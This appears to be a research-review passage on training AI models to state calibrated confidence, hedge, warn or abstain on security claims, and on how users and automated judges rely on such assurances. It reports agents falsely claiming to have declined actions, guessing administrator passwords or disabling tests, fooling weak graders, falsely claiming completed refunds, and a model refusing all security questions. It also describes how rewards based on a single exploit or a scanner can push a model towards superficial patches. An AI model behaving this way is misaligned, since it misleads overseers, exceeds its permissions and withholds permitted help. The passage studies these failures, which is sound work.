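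Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but it did so only on the unfamiliar datasets. On HotpotQA, it lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was right more often. RLCR produced much better calibration in both settings and reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from having the model analyse its own answer. Adding the analysis to the model trained for correctness alone lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

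RLCR's advantage was smaller in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, it had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for training on correctness alone. A second model, a classifier trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, also reached 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. But on unfamiliar datasets, RLCR did better than the classifier on both measures. A developer who only needs confidence for one well-defined kind of claim might therefore do as well with a classifier, but would have to run two models.

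### Lower calibration error without better ranking

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model writes, so a model that writes "95%" in nearly every attempt gets little reinforcement for "40%", even where "40%" would receive a higher reward. In their work on verbalized confidence priors, Wang and colleagues found that small reasoning models' tendency to state high confidence persists through RLCR training. Their RLCR-trained model had 39.1% lower accuracy on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

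CalibSFT was an attempt to break the habit by training the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's result, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The model practises writing these targets, with each value appearing equally often, but it imitates the reasoning only from right answers.

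Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and on unfamiliar tasks.

| | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE, but AUROC fell. An invented example with ten assurances, five of them true, shows how this can happen.

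| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Five claims with higher confidence | 95%: 4 true, 1 false | 60%: 3 true, 2 false |
| Five claims with lower confidence | 90%: 1 true, 4 false | 40%: 2 true, 3 false |
| ECE | 0.425 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Training has made the model perfectly calibrated. A user who accepts every claim above 80% confidence would have accepted all ten before training and would accept none now, which is an improvement. But a user who has time to check only the five claims with the lowest confidence would have found four of the false ones before training and would find only three now.

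The evidence on whether RLCR improves ranking is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' training curves, ECE falls while AUROC stays flat, but in their final tests the RLCR model had a higher AUROC than the untrained model. The results may also depend on the model. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on mathematics. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.20, but its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC was about the same before and after RLCR.

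Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward falls if the two numbers differ when the answer is right, or if confidence in the reasoning is high when the answer is wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar tasks, this lowered ECE further, to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.22 with RLCR to 0.17, and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

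Part of the drop in ECE may come from lowering every stated confidence, which can by itself reduce an overconfident model's ECE, as with the bug-finding prompts. With the extra terms, the reward is no longer proper, and a model gets the highest expected reward by stating slightly less than its true chance of being right. For instance, if both terms had a weight of one half, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best to state about 54%.

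Even after calibration training, models tend to use only a few different numbers. Fan and colleagues found that a user could set only 15 distinct thresholds on the confidence of RLCR-trained models in mathematics, and 12 in programming. Their own method, based on two reserved tokens, allowed 372 in mathematics and 932 in programming. Models trained with DCPO, another method that trains written confidence, gave their highest value to half of all the programming answers, so a user could not have accepted only the safest tenth.

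### Has anyone tried this on security claims?

A limited search found no study that trained a model's stated confidence on security claims, so whether these gains carry over to security is untested.

The nearest case in that search is *VulStamp* (2025), which trains a model to assess vulnerabilities in code. It scales the reward by the probability the model gives to its prediction, so the model gains more for confident right predictions and loses more for confident wrong ones. Although this resembles RLCR, it could make calibration worse if someone applied it to a stated number. Suppose a model that stated confidence $q$ gained $q$ for a right answer and lost $q$ for a wrong one. With a 60% chance of being right, it would gain 0.12 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%. It would get the highest average reward by stating 100% whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

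*VULPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to detect vulnerabilities. The model loses a point if it misses a vulnerability or reports one that a patch has already fixed, and it earns more for locating the relevant code. A reward like this could also include RLCR's penalty. Whether the resulting confidence was reliable would depend on how accurately the training labels mark claims as true or false, how many labels there are, and how closely later tasks resemble the training examples.

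### If the label is an exploit or a scanner

RLCR trains a model to predict whether its answer will be labeled correct. If that label comes from rerunning a single exploit, a stated 95% confidence that the vulnerability is fixed will come to mean a 95% chance that this exploit fails.

Suppose the oracle accepts every true claim but also accepts a share $m$ of the false ones. A claim with a chance $p$ of being true then gets a positive label with probability

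$$q^* = p + (1-p)m$$

and the model earns most by stating $q^*$. If $p$ is 60% and the oracle accepts half of the false claims, the model learns to say 80%. On Shen and colleagues' tasks, where 97% of Codex's patches stopped the original exploit but only 59% passed every check, a model trained until it predicted the exploit's result perfectly would state an average of 97%. An evaluator who used the same exploit would measure an ECE of zero.

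The reward would also affect which patches the model writes. When the stated confidence is accurate, an answer's expected reward is the square of its chance of getting a positive label. A superficial check that is certain to block the exploit has an expected reward of 1, while a real repair with a 90% chance of building and blocking the exploit has one of 0.81. Training would therefore favour the superficial patch and a claim of complete certainty about it.

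Developers already use scanner findings as labels in security training. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) lowers the reward for programs in which Bandit, a scanner for Python code, reports serious problems, and it also uses Bandit's findings as its main measure of security. A model trained to state confidence in its code's security, with those findings as labels, would learn to predict Bandit's output. If a program's only flaw was one that no Bandit rule covers, the model would get the most reward by stating a confidence near 100%.

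A third possible source of labels is another model. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) trains a model to detect vulnerabilities and uses its output to reward secure code. Such a detector may catch flaws that nobody has written a rule for, but a model trained against it can still learn to be confident in code whose flaws the detector misses.

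Random labeling errors do less damage than labels that always miss one kind of flaw. If a tenth of all labels were wrong at random, a model would learn to say 90% when it was certain a claim was true and 10% when it was certain the claim was false. Its confidence would still rank claims correctly, and an evaluator with better labels could correct the numbers. But if the labels always mark claims as true despite one kind of flaw, the model learns to treat those claims exactly like true ones, and the evaluator can't correct the numbers to separate them.

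Even in mathematics, Damani and colleagues found that mistakes by the automatic checker could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues warn that a checker's mistakes may carry over into the model's confidence. Their theory also assumes that an answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. An assurance that combines several claims would need a separate confidence and label for each.

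### Half a million labels

Expert review would give better labels, but reinforcement learning needs far more than experts could produce. Damani and colleagues had the model answer each of 15,000 mathematics problems 32 times, which makes 480,000 answers to label. Experts spent a person-week reviewing 53 of Claude Code's patches from the AI Cyber Challenge. At that rate, labelling 480,000 patches would take more than 170 person-years.

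Automatic checks with several exploits, fuzzed variants and functional tests are more practical, but someone has to build the tasks. Shen and colleagues built 213, and Siddiq and colleagues used 225. Generating more answers to the same tasks is a poor substitute for building more tasks, because Siddiq and colleagues' programs for the same task mostly passed or failed together. Training on a few hundred tasks might teach a model which of those tasks are hard without teaching it to recognize doubtful security claims elsewhere.

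The best claims to start with are probably narrow ones that a program can check exactly, such as the claim that a firewall rule lets only the web servers reach the database. A program can calculate which addresses a rule admits, so a developer could generate thousands of rules, some with an address range that is too wide, and label the claim true or false for each. The model could then practise stating its confidence in the claim. The labels would cover only the rules as written, not the live network.

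### When the work changes

A model trained on firewall rules might still state poorly calibrated confidence about storage buckets. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, ECE rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. Fan and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration when they tested RLCR on programming problems, using test suites to check whether each program worked. A model trained on programming had an ECE of 0.075, and one trained on mathematics had 0.228. The latter was about half the untrained model's 0.418, so some of the benefit carried over.

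Operational work probably differs more from these exercises than programming does from mathematics. In the exercises, the model sees the whole question and answers once, and the problem doesn't change. None of these studies trained agents to state confidence in the final report of a long job.

Attackers create a problem that more training examples can't fix. Suppose a company accepts 1,000 assurances from a perfectly calibrated model, each with a stated confidence of 95%. About 50 will be false. Attackers will look for those 50, and the stated confidence can't help the company find them first, because it is the same for all 1,000 assurances.

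A developer could test the transfer to security directly by training two copies of a model to state confidence in patches, one with labels from the original exploit alone and the other with labels from exploit variants and comparisons of ordinary behaviour. Experts would then review a few hundred patches from projects that neither copy had seen. If the copy with the stricter labels had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC on those patches, that would be the first good evidence that this kind of training can make a model's assurances more informative.

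## Training models to hedge, warn or abstain

Developers can train a model to express doubt by limiting what it claims, warning about a particular problem, or declining to give a verdict, as well as by stating a percentage.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user pastes in the access policy for a storage bucket full of invoices. In plain words, it has two statements:

```
1  The billing program may read and write every file in the bucket
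2  Anyone with a company login may read the files in "archive"
```

The user asks, "Is this policy secure?" The table gives four invented answers.

| Behaviour | Sample answer | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "The policy looks secure, but no configuration is completely safe, so consider a professional review." | Nothing beyond the bare assurance |
| Specific warning | "Statement 2 lets everyone with a login, including contractors, read old invoices. If only the finance team needs them, name that group instead." | Which line to change, and why |
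| Limited claim | "This policy gives no access to people without a company login. I haven't seen the bucket's other settings, which might." | What the policy does, and what remains open |
| Abstention with a request for evidence | "I can't tell from the policy alone whether the bucket is private. Please send the account's public-access settings and any permissions on single files." | What to look up before relying on the bucket |

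A warning can become as uninformative as the disclaimer if the model gives it about nearly every policy. Suppose 40% of policies are flawed, and a model warns about 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Then 84% of the policies it warns about are flawed. If the model instead warns about every flawed policy and 90% of the sound ones, that figure falls to 43%, barely above the original 40%, and users will soon stop reading the warnings.

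Abstention is most useful when the response identifies the missing evidence, as in the table. A bare "I can't say" does not help the user. An agent that has a tool for reading the account's settings should use it before asking the user for them.

### A score for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give a model no reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular ones and found that nine mark each answer as simply right or wrong, with nothing for "I don't know". Under that kind of marking, a guess with a 5% chance of being right beats an abstention. They propose putting a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and scoring the answer like this:

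$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer} \\ 0 & \text{abstention} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only when $q$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. With $t$ at 0.9, it loses 9, so answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

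The earlier example of 100 configurations shows how the rule applies to the question "Is this secure?" The reviewer's 28 correct flags earn 28 points. Calling the other 72 secure, when 12 of them are flawed, would earn 60 points and lose 108, bringing the total to −20, so the reviewer scores higher by abstaining on all 72. Suppose it then searches those 72 again and flags 8 of the 12 flaws it missed. Each of the remaining 64 now has a 94% chance of being secure, and calling them all secure brings the total to 60. The rule therefore rewards a model for gathering more evidence before it gives an assurance.

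The rule penalizes a false alarm as heavily as a false assurance, although the false assurance usually does more harm. An evaluator could instead deduct 9 points for a false "secure" and 1 for a false "insecure", but a model would then raise its expected score by warning whenever it thought a flaw was more likely than not.

The evaluator also has to choose the claim in advance, because a model that picks its own could earn points for near-certain statements such as "the policy file is well formed".

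### Does abstention training teach a model when to abstain?

Training one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt gives has proved difficult. In an earlier attempt, the model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how the training method adjusts rewards. For each group of answers to the same question, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

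Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at 0.9 they are 1 and −9. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training, to stop the very large penalties near a threshold of 1 from dominating.

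They trained a model with four billion parameters and tested it on mathematics, science and factual questions, so the results concern correctness in general. When the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy was still well below 90%. At those rates, a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer would give it about −0.46 points per question, which is worse than the zero it would get by never answering.

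Higher accuracy after abstention training doesn't show that a model has learned when to abstain, because training can also improve the answers themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects. They compared models at the same answer rate, which is the share of questions on which a model that may abstain gives a verdict. If a model gets a share $r_0$ of questions wrong before training and has an answer rate of $c$ afterwards, the share of its answers that are wrong is

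$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions on questions the model originally got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If it abstains on 30, and 24 of those are ones it had wrong, then 16 of its 70 answers are still wrong, or 23%. If training also corrects 5 of those 16, the error rate falls to 16%, but abstaining didn't cause that further drop.

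Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that gives a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They used three models of seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong. The figure was about the same, 84.6%, when they used the original model without TruthRL training and withheld its answer whenever repeated samples disagreed in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

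They then trained the models for accuracy alone and used a small classifier that read each model's internal activity to decide which answers to withhold. At equal answer rates, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. The classifier also lets a user choose the answer rate, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining moved its answer rate by less than five points in eight of the nine settings. For a developer who wants fewer false assurances, these results favour improving the model's security work first and filtering its verdicts afterwards, but nobody has repeated the comparison on security claims.

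Some ways of training a model to recognize its limits also make it worse at solving problems. Yang and colleagues, whose comparison of confidence signals appeared earlier, trained small models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. Fine-tuning the models to output only the choice left them with an average of 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of their original performance and usually produced better choices.

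### Agents that should stop or ask

An agent that abstains must withhold actions as well as verdicts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of general office and software tasks. The tasks in each pair differ only in one detail that makes the second wrong to carry out, such as a contradictory instruction or a failed tool. An agent passes only if it completes the first task and either declines the second or asks about it. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

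Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59% of those they should have declined. A model that could do the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the second. All 17 models have successors, so the percentages are probably out of date, but a model that is good at a task can't be relied on to decline when it should.

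The agent took the action and then claimed to have declined in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where it should have abstained. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this on about one in ten of the tasks that involved changing something. Liu and colleagues caught most of these cases by checking the record of tool calls as well as the agent's message. A security agent might delete a key and then write, "I can't confirm that nothing depends on this key, so I have not removed it." An evaluator who read only the message would score that as a proper abstention.

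*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, tests whether agents ask for help when they find missing or ambiguous information partway through a task. No model came close to the success rate it had on programming and database tasks when given complete information up front. Reinforcement learning with a reward for asking good questions improved both the questions and the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model. The improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other, which is some reason to hope that such training could also help with security work.

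However, training may not be the first thing to try. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks with an obstacle. In one task, only an administrator could change the source files. When a task needed outside help, the agent saw enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, typically within the first ten steps. In a third of the runs, it still continued to the step limit, usually 80. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they had to pass.

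Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that hit the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7% without any training. This agrees with Matter's finding that agents stopped inventing packages when they had a clear rule and a way to report the problem. The tool didn't help Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it, and a few agents handed over tasks that a retry would have solved. The handover messages nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had done and tested. After a leak, the person taking over would most need to know which keys the agent had already revoked.

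### Training a model to confess

A model can also admit a fault after it answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report on its answer when asked. This "confession" lists what the answer had to do, whether it did each thing, and where the model was unsure. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a shortcut.

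In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrongly labelled its sentences with those word counts, but reported in its confession that it had not followed the instruction.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. Read literally, that is a share of all cases, like False Trust, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of all cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

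OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the reward for confessions.

Almost all the failures to confess occurred because the model hadn't recognized that it had done anything wrong. This limits how much confessions could help with security. For example, a model might well confess that it claimed the login tests passed without running them, but not that it based an assurance about a firewall on a misread address range, because it wouldn't have detected that error.

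OpenAI's honesty training changes the same weights that produce the model's answers, which could in theory make the answers worse. The later *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an adapter to report honestly. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer. A model may also lose learned honesty during further training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that models' disclosure of their own failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, though it studies a controlled setting and does not establish how common the problem is in deployed models.

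### Warnings in infrastructure code

The best figures on missing security warnings come from tests of models with no special training to give such warnings. For *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) asked GPT-4o (through ChatGPT) and Gemini 2.0 Flash to write scripts for Ansible and Puppet, two tools that set up servers from text files. Each of the 89 scenarios was based on weaknesses in real scripts and steered the model towards an insecure choice without calling it insecure, for example by requesting an outdated method of protecting passwords. They then repeated the requests with the word "secure" added.

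| Result | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, asked for secure code | Gemini | Gemini, asked for secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, no warning | 75% | 44% | 56% | 34% |
| Insecure, with a warning | 17% | about 39% | 37% | about 58% |
| Secure | 7% | 17% | 7% | 8% |

The two "about" figures are 100% minus the published ones. Asking for secure code mostly produced more warnings. For ChatGPT, unwarned insecure scripts fell by 31 percentage points, but secure scripts rose by only 10. For Gemini, unwarned insecure scripts fell by 22 points and secure scripts rose by 1.

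A warning still helps, because the user can fix the script or reject it. But many users who asked for secure code would have received an insecure script with no warning. In one case, the user's existing script downloaded software over an unencrypted connection and had the signature check switched off. When asked for new "secure code", ChatGPT wrote a script that left the signature check off and ran every step with full administrator rights, and it didn't mention either problem. A user who asks for secure code and gets no warning will probably take the silence as an assurance, even though the model never stated one.

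The percentages are weak evidence of how current models handle ordinary requests. Both models are old, and Firouzi and colleagues chose scenarios likely to produce weaknesses and counted even minor weaknesses, such as a comment that reveals unfinished work. They also didn't report how often the models gave unnecessary warnings about secure scripts.

Another of their experiments shows why that matters. A prompt with step-by-step instructions raised ChatGPT's F1 for finding weaknesses in existing scripts from 58% to 89%. But ChatGPT did worse at spotting unnecessary administrator rights in Ansible scripts. Five scripts had this weakness, and the published rates imply that ChatGPT flagged 15, only one of them correctly.

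### Letting a vulnerability detector defer

None of the studies reviewed here trained a model to abstain on security claims. The closest work passes a trained vulnerability detector's least certain verdicts to a person.

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested seven detectors on C functions and found them right only 60% to 64% of the time, compared with about 54% for always giving the more common label. Letting CodeBERT defer its most uncertain verdicts raised its accuracy from 63% to about 75%, averaged across all possible answer rates. Deferring every wrong verdict before any right one would have raised the average to about 92%, so deferring by uncertainty achieved roughly two fifths of the possible gain.

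Recalibration sharply cut CodeBERT's ECE but barely changed this. It matters only when the rule is a fixed threshold, such as "defer everything below 90%", because it changes how many functions fall below that threshold.

*When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) proposes building abstention into the vulnerability detector. One version would add a third label, "reject", beside "vulnerable" and "clean". Another would add a separate output that learns to recognize unreliable verdicts. Program analysis tools would then examine the cases the detector declined to judge. The early results cover ordinary programming faults and code generation, and use scores adjusted after training. They don't include a vulnerability detector that has learned to abstain.

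### A fair test

Any single score for hedging, warning or abstaining is easy to game. A model can avoid giving false assurances by warning about everything, or by refusing all security questions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in OverclaimBench. It can also score well on its wording by expressing doubts that it then ignores when it acts. A fair test has to penalise all three strategies.

An evaluator could extend Liu and colleagues' pairs to sets of three by preparing three versions of each of 100 access policies: a sound one, one with a planted flaw, and one without a file needed to decide. The right responses are, respectively, an assurance, a warning that names the flaw, and an abstention that asks for the missing file. The evaluator would score a response containing a general disclaimer by the verdict that accompanies it. The table shows invented results for four models.

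| Model | False assurances, as a share of all assurances | Answer rate when the evidence is sufficient | Unneeded warnings on sound policies | All three versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives an assurance with a disclaimer | 67% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always warns | No assurances | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always abstains | No assurances | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chooses between them | 27% | 87% | 10% | 45% |

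The first column includes assurances about policies with a missing file, because those go beyond the evidence. A model that picked one of the three responses at random would get all three versions right about 4% of the time. The fourth model is clearly the best, but 27% is still a high rate of false assurances, and a reader who saw only the 45% would miss that.

If two models have different answer rates, the evaluator should withhold the least certain verdicts of the model that answers more often until the rates match, then compare errors. For agents, the evaluator should also check the tool calls and fail any run in which the agent changed the policy before or after declining to judge it. The prompt should state the penalty for a wrong verdict, so that cautious and bold models are at least given the same task.

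## Deciding when to rely on an assurance

A user who reads "the vulnerability is fixed" has to accept the statement, test it further or ask somebody to review it. The right choice depends on how likely the statement is to be true, how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a check would take. Most users judge the likelihood from the model's output alone, and experiments suggest they judge it badly.

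### Developers' confidence in assisted code

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks with security pitfalls. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 could not. In a database task, 12 of the 33 assisted participants (36%) wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 1 of the 14 others (7%). The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, but on all five they rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the unassisted group rated theirs.

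Another task was to open a file only if it was in a folder called `/safedir`. The assistant often wrote code that checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. An attacker can get past that check with a path such as `/safedir/../secrets`, because the two dots mean "go up one folder". On this task, participants with insecure answers gave the assistant an average trust score of 4.0, and those with secure answers gave it 1.5.

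These participants became overconfident even though the assistant gave them only code, with no statements about its security. The evidence that their code was less secure is weaker than the title suggests. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Later results suggest the opposite, if anything. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 159 developers built a small website with a login, using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Among the 138 working solutions, the average security score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant. The paper also describes two earlier experiments. In one,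 with 58 students, those who wrote C code with an assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. In the other, 25 students and professionals wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot on the harder of two problems.

The finding that developers are overconfident has held up better. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers each did one Java task with Copilot and another without it. None of the solutions analysed was fully secure. The developers acknowledged that their solution was insecure in only 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers seem to overrate the security of their code whether or not an AI helped write it. One participant asked Copilot to review the finished code and received several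 sound recommendations, but handed in the code without following any.

### What wording does to belief

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read models' explanations of their answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions covered general knowledge, not security. The participants' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, barely better than guessing, while the models' token probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

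Participants thought an answer was much less likely to be correct when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. They could tell from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one. A user who can run a test or call an engineer should benefit more from the same hedge.

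More detail about uncertainty can also discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people a model's answers to hard medical questions, with links for checking them. Half the answers were wrong. Highlighting the uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. A diagram that gave the uncertainty of each step in the argument reduced link-clicking from 56% to 32%, perhaps because people felt the diagram had done the checking for them. The size of that drop is doubtful, since the paper elsewhere gives lower click rates for the diagram group, 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones. None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate.

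Phrasing may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...".

### Automated judges

Companies that run many agents often have a second model read the transcripts and decide which jobs succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five such judges on simulated customer service, where a database showed what had happened. An agent might tell a customer that it had sent a refund when the database contained no refund. The highest AUROC any judge achieved in separating these false claims from real successes, under any prompt, was 0.64. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved this when Advani removed the agent's closing message, up from 0.58 with the message included.

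The judges also gave failed agents credit for sounding confident. They consistently rated failed jobs as more complete when the agent falsely claimed success than when it admitted failure. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed 20% to 25% of the verdicts. Confident language doesn't fully explain the judges' errors, though, because they did no better on a second set of tasks in which the agents wrote no closing message.

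These judges are now old, and the tasks didn't concern security. FaithDetector showed that a newer model required to match each claim to the transcript does better. But a general question such as "Did the agent complete the task?" can lead a judge to repeat the agent's assessment.

### When skipping a review pays

Let $p$ be the chance that an assurance is true, $L$ the loss if someone relies on it and it is false, and $c$ the cost of a review. Relying on it without a review costs $(1-p)L$ on average. If a review would catch any mistake, skipping it pays only when

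$$(1-p)L < c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With a $200 review and a $20,000 loss, $p$ has to exceed 99%.

| Loss if the assurance is false | Confidence needed to skip a $200 review |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80% |
| $2,000 | 90% |
| $20,000 | 99% |
| $200,000 | 99.9% |

The 0.8 threshold that researchers usually use for False Trust therefore suits claims where a mistake would be about five times as bad as having to do a review. For most security claims about a live system, a mistake would be worse than that.

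The loss $L$ should account for the chance that attackers never find the flaw. If a break-in would cost $200,000 and there is a 10% chance of one before somebody notices the problem, $L$ is $20,000. A review that catches only 70% of mistakes is worth less, which lowers the threshold slightly, from 99% to 98.6%. The rule also treats a rare disaster the same as frequent small losses with the same average cost, so a company that couldn't survive the disaster should review the claim even when the threshold is met.

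The rule requires the actual probability that the claim is true, which may be far from the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in claims that are true only 60% of the time, and a review costs $200. If relying on a false claim would lead to a $20,000 loss, the user would choose a review at either probability, because skipping it would lose $1,000 on average at 95% and $8,000 at 60%. If the loss would be $2,000, those averages fall to $100 and $800, so a user who trusted the stated confidence would wrongly skip the review. Over a hundred such claims, that user would save $20,000 in reviews and lose about $80,000. Overconfidence of this size leads to the wrong choice for any loss between $500 and $4,000.

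Establishing that a model's assurances are true 99% of the time is expensive. By the rule of three, reviewers must check about 300 randomly chosen assurances and find none false, which costs about $60,000 at $200 per review. That expense makes sense for a kind of claim that a company receives thousands of times, such as that a new firewall rule admits only certain addresses. No such record of reviewed assurances will exist for a one-off claim about a database.

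### Correcting stated confidence from past results

To recalibrate a model's stated confidence, a user needs a set of the model's past claims of one kind, the confidence it stated for each, and a reliable check of whether each was true. The user should choose the claims at random, because claims that somebody already suspected will be false more often than the rest. In this invented record of 200 claims that a vulnerability was fixed, the share of claims that were true doesn't always rise with the model's stated confidence.

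| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | After isotonic regression | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 45% | 51% |
| 80% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 55% | 53% |
| 90% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 60% | 57% |
| 95% | 60 | 33 | 55% | 60% | 60% |

Isotonic regression adjusts the observed success rates so that they never fall as the stated confidence rises. The first two rows already satisfy this. In the last two, the rate drops from 65% to 55%, so the method merges them. Together they have 72 true claims out of 120, so both get a corrected value of 60%.

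Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. It turns the stated confidence $s$ into log-odds, $x = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

A computer chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make the recorded results most probable. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the confidence doesn't change. Here $a$ is about 0.19 and $b$ is about −0.14. Because $a$ is so close to zero, the stated confidence does little to distinguish true claims from false ones. For a stated confidence of 95%, $x$ is 2.94, and the formula gives 60%.

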